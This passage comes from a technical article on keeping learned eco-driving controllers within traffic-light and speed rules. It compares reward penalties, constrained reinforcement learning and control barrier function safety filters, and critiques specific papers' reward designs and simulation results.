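If the car knows when the yellow will begin, it needs to slow only when it would otherwise arrive too late. A car that will be 58 m from the line when the yellow begins can stop at the line if it responds 0.28 seconds earlier, when it is 63 m away. The longest notice any car at 18 m/s needs in order to obey is only 0.5 seconds, the shortfall in the yellow (3.5 − 3). Braking at a gentler 1.5 m/s² raises that to 3.5 seconds. The 200 m message range that Zhu and colleagues assume gives 11 seconds at this speed, so most of that notice is for comfort and saving energy. These figures depend on an accurate forecast, which a traffic-responsive signal may not provide. In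 *Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles with Human-Driven Traffic*, the signal can change its phase lengths only in ways that do not interfere with the plans of automated cars already on the approach.

The calculation is harder when two lights are close together. Suppose the second stop line is 50 m beyond the first, and its light turns red 2.5 seconds after the car crosses the first at 18 m/s. The car can cover only 45 m in that time and needs 63 m to stop, so it left the recoverable set when it lawfully passed the first light on green. To be able to stop at the second line, it would have to cross the first at no more than about 16 m/s, and it can choose that speed only if it has the second light's timing in advance.

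*Energy-efficient predictive control for connected, automated driving under localization uncertainty* computes similar sets for a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead. One set contains the states from which the car can be behind the line when the red ends, and the other contains the states from which it can be past the line by a chosen deadline. The planner's last predicted state must lie in both sets, because the planner has already chosen which green to catch. This is stricter than requiring only that some lawful continuation exists, but it means the solver does not have to make a non-convex choice between the two sets.

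The paper builds each set backwards from recorded drives. The method starts with the target region, for example everything behind the line, and finds the recorded states whose actions lead into that region with a margin for positioning error. It then fills in the states between them and repeats the procedure for each earlier time step. The paper proves that the car can reach the target from every state in the set, assuming bounded positioning errors and a correct prediction of the car ahead. However, the controller can violate the condition on the last state for a heavy penalty, in case the data are too sparse or another car cuts in. The rule against being past the line on red remains a hard constraint, but only within the few seconds that the planner covers.

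### A lower speed limit ahead

A falling speed limit also requires early action, but passing is not an option, so the car must brake in time. Slowing from 18 to 10 m/s at 3 m/s² takes about 37 m, or 46 m if the car needs half a second to respond. A check that covered only the next 0.1-second step would detect no violation until the car was within 1.8 m of the sign. Meeting the lower limit would then require a deceleration of more than 60 m/s².

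A planner can look further ahead, but it needs to see about 3.2 seconds ahead for the lower limit and 6.5 seconds, or 65 steps, for the red light. Derajić points out that a longer horizon takes more computing time and that a finite horizon alone cannot ensure safety after it ends. The remedy is to require that the car can continue safely from the last predicted state. For a red light, the car must still be far enough from the line to stop. A planner with this condition can look only 2 seconds ahead and still account for a stop that takes 6.5 seconds. Some safety filters use the same idea.

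The two rules also affect each other. If the limit drops to 10 m/s at 30 m before the stop line, a car obeying the limit needs at least 3 seconds to cover the last 30 m. A car that has not reached the sign when a 3-second yellow begins therefore cannot pass lawfully. Without the lower limit, it could have passed from up to 54 m away.

### Wet roads, gradients and heavy vehicles

Weaker or delayed braking moves the stopping boundary further from the line. On a slope, gravity changes the net deceleration by about 0.1 m/s² for each 1% of gradient. The table applies this to a car at 18 m/s and adds two cases with assumed values for a wet road and a loaded truck.

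| Case | Braking b | Delay δ | Stopping distance | Yellow needed | Gap with a 3.5 s yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level road | 3.0 m/s² | 0.5 s | 63 m | 3.5 s | none |
| 5% downgrade | 2.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 74 m | 4.1 s | 11 m |
| Wet road | 2.0 m/s² | 0.5 s | 90 m | 5.0 s | 27 m |
| Loaded truck | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 s | 99 m | 5.5 s | 36 m |

A car may still be able to brake at 3 m/s² on a slope or a wet road by using more of its braking capacity, but only if the tyres have enough grip. *Energy-efficient predictive control for connected, automated driving under localization uncertainty* makes this kind of assumption, because its model commands the net acceleration and leaves slope and drag to a lower-level controller.

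Engineers can compensate for downgrades with a longer yellow, but only up to a maximum length. In the Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Yellow Change Interval for Through Movement*, the yellow on a road with a 40 mph limit lasts 4.7 seconds on level ground and 5.4 on a 5% downgrade. The formula gives 6.4 seconds for a 10% downgrade, but the table stops at 6, the maximum in US federal guidance. At 50 mph, the assumed actual speed of traffic in the table, this leaves a dilemma zone of about 9 m.

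Weather and vehicle type are harder to build into a fixed yellow. Li (2011), in *Design of Wet Surface Traffic Signal Timing Change Intervals*, measured how rain and wet pavement affect drivers' reaction times and braking, to design yellows for those conditions. Ong (2014) did the same for buses, with 36 bus drivers, and produced tables of yellow times for different shares of buses in traffic. Vehicle length also matters where a vehicle has to clear the intersection before the red. At 18 m/s, the 73.5 ft (22 m) truck that US road designers use as a standard takes about a second longer to clear than a 5 m car.

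A controller that overestimates its braking will treat some unrecoverable states as recoverable. If it assumes 3 m/s² on a road that allows only 2, and begins its response 63 m from a red light, the car crosses the line at more than 10 m/s. Assuming a low value is safer, but the effect on driving depends on the signal information available. With known timing, the car brakes earlier and more gently for red lights but can still pass through the same greens, because the condition for passing does not involve b. If the controller is told only that the yellow lasts 3 seconds, assuming 2 m/s² instead of 3 lowers its safe approach speed from 15 to 10 m/s at every green light.

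## Why a penalty for running a red light does not forbid it

A policy trained with penalties has to learn where the edge of the recoverable set lies by running red lights in simulation and scoring badly for it, because training does not give it the stopping-distance formula. The eco-driving study by Zhu and colleagues, first released in 2021 and revised in 2023, documents such a set of penalties in detail. Designers still use this approach. For example, the electric-bus controller in *PriEco-DRL* (2026) also handles safety through penalties.

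### A reward with a traffic-light term

At each one-second step, Zhu and colleagues' policy receives the reward

r = clip(r_obj + r_vel + r_batt + r_tfc, −1, 1).

The term r_obj penalizes the trip by 0.001 per gram of fuel and 0.005 per second. The term r_vel subtracts 0.002 for every m/s above the speed limit and penalizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The term r_batt penalizes a battery charge outside the permitted range, and r_tfc deals with traffic lights. The clip function turns any total below −1 into −1 and any total above 1 into 1.

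The traffic-light term depends on an indicator with four values. The indicator stays at 0 until the car is within its *critical braking distance*, v²/(2b_max), the stopping distance at maximum braking with no response delay. Within that distance, the simulator checks the colour of the light and, on green, compares the distance to the line with the farthest the car could travel before the green ends.

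| Indicator | Situation | Penalty for failing to obey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outside the critical braking distance | None yet |
| 1 | Inside it, on green, with enough time to pass | 0.25, plus 0.01 per metre still to go in the last second of green |
| 2 | Inside it, on green, without enough time to pass | 0.25, plus 0.02 per m/s of speed when crossing on red |
| 3 | Inside it, on red | The same as for 2 |

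A car whose indicator is 2 has already left the recoverable set, because it can neither stop before the line nor reach it on green. The penalty comes too late to help that car. It is useful only if training also changes the controller's actions at earlier steps, when the car was still far enough away to slow down.

Zhu and colleagues hide the indicator from the policy. They explain that a policy that can observe it comes to depend on it, which occasionally leads the car into a violation. The indicator is only a rule of thumb, since it ignores how much acceleration the engine and motor can deliver. The printed formula for the greatest distance also includes one second too many. For a car at 13 m/s with 5 seconds of green left, a limit of 18 m/s and an acceleration of 3 m/s², it gives 101 m, although the car can cover only about 86 m.

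### What clipping does

With these penalties, worse violations lower the reward more, which Zhu and colleagues recommend because the policy can then learn which way to improve. But the reward is clipped at −1, so all violations beyond a certain size get the same penalty. According to their text, the reward reaches −1 when a car that could have caught the green misses it by more than 75 m, or when a car that could not have caught it crosses faster than 7.5 m/s. Crossing on red at 8 m/s then gets the same penalty as crossing at 18 m/s, so braking from 18 to 8 does not improve the reward. (The printed coefficient of 0.02 would put the speed threshold at 37.5 m/s. A coefficient of 0.1 would match the text.) *PriEco-DRL* similarly subtracts 3 from its bus controller's reward when the bus enters a stop area faster than 2.6 m/s, regardless of how much faster.

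Because clipping applies to the sum of the four terms, one violation can also remove the penalty for another. A battery charge 10 percentage points outside its range already brings the reward to −1, so running a light in the same second does not lower it further.

Zhu and colleagues clip the reward because other studies found that clipping improves training overall, and because it reduces the influence of their approximate indicator. They also report that clipping slows learning considerably and in some cases prevents it, since a reward that is −1 everywhere doesn't show which actions are better. To compensate, they rely on the variety of the 10,000 training trips and reset the car's speed and battery charge to random values every 100 steps. The resets put the policy in situations it would rarely reach on its own, such as approaching a red light at full speed with little room left.

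### What the experiment showed

On the 100 test trips, the policy averaged 41.0 miles per gallon, compared with 33.8 for the model of a human driver, a fuel saving of 17.5%. The ideal solution, which uses advance knowledge of every light, reached 47.5.

The evidence on obeying the rules is weaker. During training, Zhu and colleagues regularly tested the policy on 40 of the training trips and counted a trip as complete only if the car broke no constraint. They plot the share of complete trips but don't state its final value, and their comparison on the 100 test trips covers fuel, time and battery charge but not violations. Even completing all 40 trips would be weak evidence, because a policy that breaks a rule on one trip in twenty would still complete all 40 about 13% of the time. The simulation was also easier than a real road because the signal timing was exact and there were no other vehicles.

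Penalties can't guarantee safety, so Zhu and colleagues rely on a downstream control module to do so, and they cite two studies that add safety filters to learned planners for real cars. This is reasonable, but the guarantee then comes entirely from the filter. The fuel saving is also somewhat uncertain, because they measured it without a filter. Most of the saving should remain if the filter seldom intervenes, but how often it would intervene depends on the violation rate, which the paper doesn't give. They leave a rigorous analysis of the hard constraints to future work. A later paper from the same research centre at Ohio State University, *Safe Model-Based Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Eco-Driving*, addresses safe learning for the same kind of car.

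The problem persists even with far more computing power. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving policy trained in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Adding a reward for obeying traffic lights reduced the policy's red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six of its overall scores fell. The simulator gives the policy the state of each light directly, so the remaining violations cannot be explained by a camera misreading the colour.

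### When running the light pays

Suppose that going through a light instead of waiting is worth G in reward, and that entering on red costs P. If going leads to a violation with probability p, then going is better on average when

G − pP > 0,  that is,  p < G/P.

With G = 40 and P = 1,000, the threshold is 4%. Suppose a traffic-responsive signal may end its green early, so that a car at a certain distance has a 3% chance of entering on red if it keeps going. The best policy under this reward keeps going every time and runs the light in 3 of every 100 such cases. Better training can't correct this, because the policy already has the highest possible expected reward. A larger penalty lowers the threshold only in proportion, so a threshold of one in a million would require a P of 40 million.

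In Zhu and colleagues' reward, a 30-second wait lowers the reward by 0.15, and clipping limits the penalty for a violation to 1. Avoiding that wait would therefore justify at least a 15% risk of a violation. This weakness is mostly hidden in their simulation because the timing is exact and there is no other traffic. A given sequence of actions either breaks the rule or does not, so the probability of a violation, p, is 0 or 1, and any penalty larger than the gain, G, is enough. If the signal could change early, the same reward would favour risking a violation to save time.

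Zhu and colleagues advise making the penalties for breaking constraints at least ten times as large as the terms for fuel and time. They found that the exact size hardly matters once the penalties outweigh whatever the car can gain by breaking the rules. The printed coefficients are not always large enough to do this. The penalty for exceeding the speed limit by 3 m/s is 0.006 per second, about the same as the 0.005 for time. A car that would miss a green light by 30 m at the speed limit can catch it by driving 3 m/s too fast for 10 seconds. This adds a penalty of 0.06 but avoids a penalty of 0.15 for waiting, so speeding gives the car a lower total penalty, leaving fuel and jerk aside.

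The red-light penalty has a similar gap at very low speed. A car that waits through the last 60 seconds of a red light loses 0.30, but it loses only 0.27 if it creeps over the line at 1 m/s. With the coefficient that matches the text, creeping would lose 0.35 and would score better than waiting only if the remaining red lasted longer than 70 seconds. In both cases the highest reward goes to a car that breaks the law, though Zhu and colleagues do not report either behaviour and their policy may never have learned it.

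A finite penalty can be enough. Suppose that a lawful course of action exists, and that training really does find the best policy. Then no violation pays if

P > G_max / p_min,

where G_max is the most that the car could gain by taking a risk, and p_min is the smallest probability of a violation, other than zero, that any policy open to it can have. With exact timing, p_min is 1. If the signal ends early in one cycle out of 50 and nothing else is uncertain, a single gamble has a p of 0.02, and the penalty has to be 50 times as large as the gain. Sometimes there is no smallest probability. If the brakes respond after a random delay with no upper limit, for example, the car can always reduce its risk a little by leaving a little more room, but it can never reduce it to zero. Some risk is then always small enough to be worth taking, whatever the penalty.

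### How discounting shrinks the penalty

The calculation so far counts a future penalty in full. But with Yang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9 per 0.1-second step, a penalty of 1,000 five seconds ahead counts as only about 5.

Suppose that holding its speed earns the car 1 more per step than braking does. Discounted over all future steps, this advantage is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For a car with n steps to go before it reaches the line, braking has the higher value if

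P > g / ((1 − γ)γⁿ),

where g is the advantage per step. On a dry road, a car at 18 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² has to begin its response 63 m from the line. If it kept going from there, it would cross 3.5 seconds later, so n is 35 and the penalty has to exceed 400. A penalty of 1,000 is large enough, and the car stops. On the wet road from the previous section, with braking at 2 m/s², the last chance to stop comes 90 m from the line, 5 seconds before crossing. Now n is 50 and the penalty has to exceed 1,900. With a penalty of 1,000, the car runs the light, even though the violation is certain and the policy can predict it perfectly.

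A discount factor closer to 1 solves this particular problem. Zhu and colleagues use 0.999 per one-second step, so a penalty five seconds ahead keeps 99.5% of its weight, but the policy then has to learn from rewards that arrive much later than the actions that caused them.

### Rare violations and errors in learned values

The policy can learn from a penalty only if it commits violations during training, and these become rarer as it improves. Zhu and colleagues collect 400 episodes of 50 steps before each policy update, or about 5.6 hours and 250 km of driving. At one light per kilometre, that is 250 lights. A mistake that occurs at one light in 10,000 would then appear about once in 40 updates, and the policy would learn only from approaches without that mistake in between.

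The penalty also comes late. A car that runs a red light at 18 m/s may have made its mistake several seconds earlier and received no penalty in the steps between. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Eco-driving Strategy for Connected Electric Vehicles at Signalized Intersection*, identify delayed and sparse rewards for red-light violations as a problem. Zhu and colleagues point out that changing how the car crosses an intersection takes a sequence of different actions. They add a bonus for randomness to the training objective because otherwise the policy tends to settle too early on a worse way of driving.

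Most algorithms connect a late penalty with an earlier action by training a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate the total future reward from each state. With Zhu and colleagues' settings, a penalty five steps after an action directly contributes about a third of its weight to that action's score. The rest comes through the critic's estimates, so errors in them become errors in the policy.

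Such errors matter most when going and waiting have nearly equal values. With G = 40, P = 1,000 and a 5% risk, going is worse than waiting by only 10. A critic whose estimates are off by 20 in either direction can easily rank going above waiting. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018), which also penalizes entering on red with a sparse signal, describes this effect for another rule. Its car should leave a risky lane after overtaking, but if the penalty for being in that lane is small, variance in the learned values can obscure it.

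A different problem arises near the edge of the recoverable set, where the true value can drop by the whole penalty within a metre or so because a car past the edge can no longer stop in time. Neural networks tend to smooth out such steps. If the smoothed drop begins too early, the car brakes sooner than necessary, and if it begins too late, the car crosses on red.

Designers can make critical situations more common in training. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, note that recorded traffic rarely contains situations that call for maximum braking, so they combine recorded movements of the car ahead with artificial ones from a random process. They also criticize earlier studies for penalizing signal violations only sparsely, and design a reward that covers the decision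 to stop or go on yellow. The policy receives the colour of the light and the distance to the line, but not the time left before the light changes. Kumar and colleagues report that both algorithms they trained handled the safety-critical tests, which included obeying the signal. These results show that a carefully designed penalty can work in the situations its designers anticipated, but they do not bound the violation rate in others. A version of Yang and colleagues' agent with penalties but no safety filter ran red lights.

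### Large penalties and cars that stand still

The obvious response to all this is to make the penalty very large. But an untrained policy acts almost at random and runs many lights. Suppose that getting through a light earns 40, running it on red costs 1,000, and standing still until the simulated run ends costs 100. Going is better than standing still only if

40 − 1,000p > −100,

which means a violation probability below 14%. A beginner that runs half its lights does far better by not moving. And once it stops moving, it no longer gathers the experience that would bring its violation rate below 14%. With a penalty of 10,000, it would have to get below 1.4% before driving became worthwhile at all.

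Yang and colleagues warn about this kind of failure. Zhu and colleagues' random resets offer some protection because they keep putting moving cars on the road whatever the policy has learned. Clipping also keeps the penalty from growing too large.

A milder failure is for the car to crawl. At 5 m/s it can stop within 7 m, so it can approach any light with little risk. If the policy doesn't know when the light will change, a large penalty makes a slow approach the best choice even when most lights stay green. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Method for Urban Eco-Driving* treats this as the central problem of penalties in eco-driving: high penalties make policies so conservative that they lose much of the energy saving and hold up traffic. This is not inevitable, since Kumar and colleagues' policies kept closer to the car ahead than human drivers did, even without timing information.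 But the designer has to find a penalty large enough to make violations acceptably rare and small enough to keep the car from stopping or crawling, and such a value may not exist, especially if the signal's timing is very uncertain.

### A limit on the average number of violations

Instead of choosing a penalty, a designer can state how many violations are acceptable and let training find the penalty that achieves it. Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost that training counts separately from the reward. The problem is then

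maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward of the policy π, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. If each red-light violation costs 1 and nothing is discounted, J_C is the average number of violations.

A common way to solve it uses a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a price per violation. Training improves the policy for the combined score

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

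and adjusts the price after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. The price rises when there are too many violations and falls when there are fewer than the limit allows. Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use a variant for intersections without signals, where the cost measures the risk of a collision. In the form they print, only an excess over the limit counts, so the price can rise but never fall. They compare the multiplier to a penalty coefficient, and the G/P calculation does still apply, with λ in place of P.

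Suppose that in 100 of every 1,000 approaches, the green may end early. Going through one of these 100 lights is worth 40 and carries a 4% risk of a violation, while the other 900 carry no risk. The designer sets d to 0.001 violations per approach and α to 10,000, and the penalty λ starts at 500. At that penalty, the policy accepts risks of up to 8%, so it goes at all 100 lights and causes 4 violations per 1,000 approaches. The limit is 1, so λ rises by 30 in each round until it passes 1,000. The policy then waits at all 100 lights and causes no violations, so λ falls by 10 in each round until it drops below 1,000 and the policy goes again. λ then stays near 1,000, and the policy goes in about a quarter of the rounds, causing on average exactly one violation per 1,000 approaches.

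The result satisfies the constraint, but each of those violations comes from taking a known 4% risk. Under a limit on the average, the best policy takes risks where they bring the greatest gain, and the 900 safe approaches offset the 100 dangerous ones. This is acceptable for some rules. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses limits of this kind in its driving experiments to restrict how often events like driving too fast may occur. Average limits suit red lights poorly, because a single violation can kill someone.

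The average limit forbids violations only when d = 0, because the average can be exactly zero only if the probability of any violation is zero. But with d = 0, each violation in training raises the penalty weight, and the weight can never fall. The policy then has the same problems as with a very large penalty, and it may learn to stand still.

Violation rates near a small limit are also hard to measure. With 250 lights per update and a true rate of 0.001, about 78% of batches contain no violation, and the rest have a measured rate of at least 0.004. Changes in the multiplier are therefore mostly due to chance unless training averages over many batches. Leng and colleagues judge that methods of this type ensure only limited safety and can still violate constraints severely in complex situations.

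### A limit in every state

Some newer methods apply the limit to each state separately, so that safe approaches can't pay for dangerous ones. Leng and colleagues require

Q_C(s, a) ≤ d

whenever the car takes action a in state s. Here Q_C is the expected future cost after that action, again with later costs discounted. At a traffic light, with a cost of 1 for entering on red, it is roughly the probability that the car will run the light. With d = 0.01, the policy may no longer go at any of the 100 lights with a 4% risk, however many harmless ones it passes. But it may go at every light with a risk of 0.9%, and if all 1,000 approaches are like that, it can cause 9 violations while satisfying the limit everywhere.

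In Leng and colleagues' method, a separate critic learns Q_C from the car's costs in simulation. They train two copies and use the higher estimate, because underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. A Lagrange multiplier first steers the policy towards roughly safe actions. If an action's estimated risk is still too high, a correction step searches for a nearby action within the limit by repeatedly adjusting the original in the direction that reduces the estimate. The car has to act in time, so the search stops after a fixed number of attempts, even if it has not found an action within the limit. In simulated tests at intersections without signals, the method had a lower collision rate than other algorithms.

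The guarantee such a limit gives depends on the threshold d and the critic Q_C. It would be strongest if Q_C were exact and d were zero. An action that passed would then have no chance of leading to a violation as long as the car followed the policy afterwards. Every state with such an action would belong to the recoverable set, and the car would never leave that set.

With a limit above zero, part of the argument fails in random traffic even if the critic is exact. Leng and colleagues define a feasible region in which the expected cost stays within the limit, and state that a car in this region remains there. However, an action with a 4% risk is within a 5% limit. In 96 cases out of 100 the next state may be completely safe, but in the other 4 the car may be too close to stop before a light that has just turned red. In those 4 cases the car has left the region and no correction can bring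 it back.

With a learned critic, the proof applies only to the critic's estimates of risk. If the critic assigns zero risk to a car that is 60 m from a red light and needs 63 m to stop, the car passes the test and then runs the light. The critic is also least reliable in situations that were rare in training, where an independent check would be most useful. Limiting the risk in every state corrects the main fault of limiting only the average, but it still depends on learned estimates of rare events.

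Leng and colleagues contrast these methods with others that project each unsafe action onto a set of safe ones. The projection methods give better protection in individual states and can avoid violations even during training, but they usually need an accurate model of how the system moves, or other prior knowledge. This is a serious obstacle in general driving, where the model has to include what other people will do, but a much smaller one at a red light, where it needs little more than the car's position, speed, braking and the signal timing. Li and colleagues take advantage of this by rewriting the signal rule as linear limits on the car's state that change over time, and *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Method for Urban Eco-Driving* replaces high penalties with a layer that maps each action into a safe range.

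## Correcting each action with a control barrier function

Near a traffic light, a controller can use the car's position, its speed and the signal timing to calculate which accelerations are safe. A *safety filter* uses this calculation to check each action of the learned policy, and replaces the action if it would break a constraint. The check has to take effect well before the stop line. A *control barrier function* does this by limiting only the current acceleration, so the filter does not have to predict the rest of the approach.

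### The barrier condition

The designer chooses a function h of the car's state and the time that is zero or positive wherever the car counts as safe. These states form the safe set, and its edge is where h = 0. By Nagumo's theorem, a classical result on differential equations, the car stays in the set if h never decreases at the edge. A filter that acted only at the edge would intervene late and abruptly, so the usual condition limits the rate of decrease everywhere:

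dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive number called the gain. (The general version replaces κh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) If h is 1.5 and κ is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 1.5 per second, and this limit tightens as h shrinks. After t seconds h is still at least 1.5e^(−t), which never reaches zero. Control theorists call a set *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves it.

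The result requires that the car start inside the set and that, at every point of the set, some available acceleration satisfy the condition. Published designs often simply assume that the second requirement holds. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025) note in *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* that most methods for barriers that change with time need an explicit model of the change or assume very large or even unlimited control inputs. A fixed-time signal provides such a model, but a car's braking is limited.

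### Two barriers for a traffic light

Yang and colleagues turn each arrival window into a limit on speed. Let p be the position of the stop line, r the time when the red starts and B a buffer in seconds. For a car that is to pass in the current green, the barrier is

h = v − (p − x)/(r − t − B) ≥ 0.

The fraction is the constant speed that would bring the car to the line B seconds before the red, so h is the amount by which the car exceeds it. With T = r − t − B for the time left, differentiating gives dh/dt = a + h/T. With κ = 1, the barrier condition becomes

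a ≥ −h(1 + 1/T),

which is a shorter way of writing the inequality in the paper.

Suppose the car is 100 m from the line at 14 m/s, the red starts in 10 seconds and B is 2 seconds. The car has 8 seconds, so it needs an average of 12.5 m/s, and h is 1.5. The condition is then a ≥ −1.5 × 1.125 ≈ −1.69 m/s². If the policy proposes braking at 3 m/s², the filter reduces this to 1.69 m/s². The permitted braking shrinks as the car slows towards the speed it needs, and reaches zero when h does.

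For a car that is to wait for the next green, starting at g, the barrier limits the speed from above:

h = (p − x)/(g − t) − v ≥ 0,  which gives  a ≤ h(1 + 1/(g − t)).

A car that respects this limit cannot reach the line before the light turns green. The ratio (p − x)/(g − t) changes at the rate h/(g − t), so it never falls while h is at least zero, and the remaining distance p − x stays positive until the green. A lower speed bound, with the same form as the passing barrier, makes the car arrive before the next red.

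### Finding the nearest permitted action

The filter looks for the permitted acceleration a that is closest to the policy's proposal â:

minimize (a − â)² subject to the constraints.

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimization with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Besides the signal barriers, the constraints include 4 m/s² limits on acceleration and braking, and a speed limit of 18 m/s, applied to the speed after one time step. Another barrier keeps a gap to the car ahead. The gap must cover a standstill distance of 2 m, the distance driven in the desired headway of 1.8 seconds, and extra room for braking when the gap is shrinking.

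Because a is the only variable, each constraint is an upper or lower limit on it. The program therefore reduces to clipping, which keeps the proposed value if it lies between the limits and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit.

The vehicle can cross during the current green or the next one, so the constraint again contains an "or". Yang and colleagues avoid integer variables by solving the program once for each green and keeping the result that changes the proposed action less. They leave out later greens for simplicity.

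### Training with the filter in place

Yang and colleagues keep the filter in place during training, so the car executes only corrected actions. Their energy figures are therefore more informative than those of Zhu and colleagues, who measured theirs without a filter.

The paper also differentiates through the program. Training adjusts the network by calculating how a small change in its parameters would change the result. If the filter alters the action, this calculation has to include the derivative of the executed acceleration with respect to the proposed one. The paper obtains this derivative by differentiating the equations that an optimal solution of the program satisfies.

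For a single acceleration, the derivative is 1 when the filter leaves the proposal alone, so learning proceeds as usual, and 0 when a limit applies, because a slightly different proposal leads to the same executed action. A derivative of 0 gives no information about which way to change the proposal. Instead, the reward discourages unsafe proposals by subtracting a multiple of (â − a)², which affects the policy through ordinary trial and error. The paper credits the differentiable layer with easing training, but none of the seven controllers it compares omits only the differentiation, so the contribution of differentiation is unknown.

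### What the simulations found

Yang and colleagues simulated 10 electric vehicles on a road with four fixed-time lights, 200 to 250 m apart. Each red lasted 5 to 10 seconds and each green 10 to 12, so the whole group could not pass in a single green. Between 20% and 80% of the vehicles were connected, meaning they received the signal timing and used the controller under test. A standard car-following model drove the others. They ran each setting five times with different random values.

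In another set of runs, the vehicle ahead of a connected car braked suddenly at 4 m/s², and the connected cars used signal timings that put the start of each red 2 seconds too late. Neither disturbance had occurred in training. The table gives the number of red-light violations when 20, 40, 60 and 80% of vehicles were connected.

| Controller | Regular runs | Disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with penalties only | 13, 10, 5, 4 | 17, 15, 11, 9 |
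| Learned, with a guard on current speed | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 2, 1 |
| Trajectory planner | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 17, 17, 13, 10 |
| Hand-written, with barriers | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned, with barriers | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Collisions followed a similar pattern. At a 20% share, the penalty-only policy had 6 collisions in the regular runs and 19 in the disturbed ones, while the policy with barriers had none in either. The guard on current speed prevented collisions in the regular runs but allowed 13 in the disturbed ones. It keeps the current speed within a feasible range but doesn't ensure that the car can stay in that range later.

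The table shows no violations for the hand-written controller, which uses barriers but no learning. The barriers therefore explain the absence of violations, and the learned policy contributes something other than preventing them.

With 20% of the vehicles automated, the learned policy with barriers used 22.3% less energy than an all-human group, and at 80% it used 26.5% less. The hand-written controller with barriers used 1.6% more at 20% and 1.2% less at 80%. The group took about two minutes to pass all four lights under every controller, so the learned policy's saving did not come from a slower trip. Part of it came from basing each car's reward on the energy use of the vehicles behind it as well as its own. With barriers but without that reward, the saving was 17.0% at the lowest share and 21.7% at the highest. The penalty-only policy saved 12.5% and 17.3% respectively, even though it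 ran red lights instead of waiting at them.

The savings depend on how early the car receives the signal timing. At a 40% share, the saving was 13.0% with a radio range of 100 m and 24.8% with a range of 300 m. The policy with barriers had no violations at any range tested. The relative saving was also larger in smaller groups, at 33.0% for four vehicles and 22.2% for fourteen.

The comparison may understate how well penalties can work. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation a few seconds ahead counts for very little, which handicaps a policy that must learn about red lights from penalties far more than one whose filter calculates the limit directly. The results show that barriers can protect a policy trained with this low discount factor, but the paper does not test a penalty-only policy with a factor of 0.99 or higher, which might have run fewer lights.

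The all-human group also ran 5 red lights in the regular runs, even though the simulator makes human-driven cars brake for an imaginary vehicle at the stop line during red. A likely reason is that the simulation treats yellow as red, so the imaginary vehicle can appear when a car is already too close to stop. The paper does not state whether its counts for mixed groups include the human-driven cars. Five runs per setting are also too few to establish a low violation rate.

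### Where the guarantee stops

Yang and colleagues say their method has theoretical safety guarantees, but they do not prove that the quadratic program always has a solution. On an open road, a solution exists whenever the car is inside the safe set, because the car can hold its speed constant. If the barriers for one of the two greens are at least zero, each lower limit on a is zero or negative and each upper limit is zero or positive, so constant speed satisfies them. Constant speed also respects the speed limit and the limits on acceleration.

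This argument fails when other traffic is in the way. The barriers for both greens include a lower speed bound that stays above zero until the car reaches the line, so the car is not allowed to stop before the line. If a stationary queue ahead would force it to stop, the program has no solution, and the paper does not specify what the car should do.

The printed barrier condition for the car ahead omits that car's acceleration, so when the follower is closing in, the condition is exact only if the car ahead holds its speed. The sudden braking in the disturbed runs violates this assumption, so the barrier theorem does not imply that those runs would be free of collisions. No collisions occurred in them, which is evidence that the following distance was generous.

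#### Starting outside the safe set

The car from the first example, 150 m from the line at 13 m/s with 15 seconds of red left, starts outside the safe set. The waiting barrier allows only 10 m/s, so h is −3. The car can still stop well before the line, since braking at 4 m/s² would take about 21 m. It counts as unsafe under this barrier because it would reach the line while the light is still red if it kept its current speed.

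From such a start, the condition still pushes h back towards zero. It requires the car to brake at 3.2 m/s² at first, and the shortfall shrinks as 3e^(−t), so after three seconds the car is only 0.15 m/s too fast. But a car that started 1 m/s faster would have to brake at more than 4 m/s², and the program would have no solution even though the car had about 125 m to spare.

A car can start out unsafe whenever a new barrier takes over. Wiltz and Dimarogonas prove an invariance result that allows a barrier to jump at certain moments, but only if every state that was safe just before the jump is still safe just after it. Nothing ensures this at a traffic light. If a car crosses one stop line at 16 m/s when the next line is 200 m ahead and that line's next usable green is 15 seconds away, the car is immediately 2.7 m/s too fast.

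*Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem at roundabouts, where cars often violate the merging constraint for the next section as they enter it. In its method, the designer chooses a curve along which h rises from its negative starting value to zero at a set time, and the controller makes h follow that curve exactly. For the car at 13 m/s, raising h to zero at a constant rate over three seconds would need braking of about 1.2 m/s² instead of 3.2 m/s². An optimizer can shape the curve to suit the brakes, but the car is guaranteed to recover on time only if the brakes can deliver the deceleration the curve requires.

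#### Switching between greens

The rule for choosing between greens also weakens the guarantee, because it compares the sizes of the two corrections and ignores whether the car is in either safe set. Suppose a car is 60 m from the line and travelling at 6.2 m/s. With B = 2 seconds, it has 10 seconds to pass in the current green, which requires at least 6.0 m/s, so it is in the safe set for passing. The next green starts in 17 seconds, and waiting for it allows at most 3.5 m/s.

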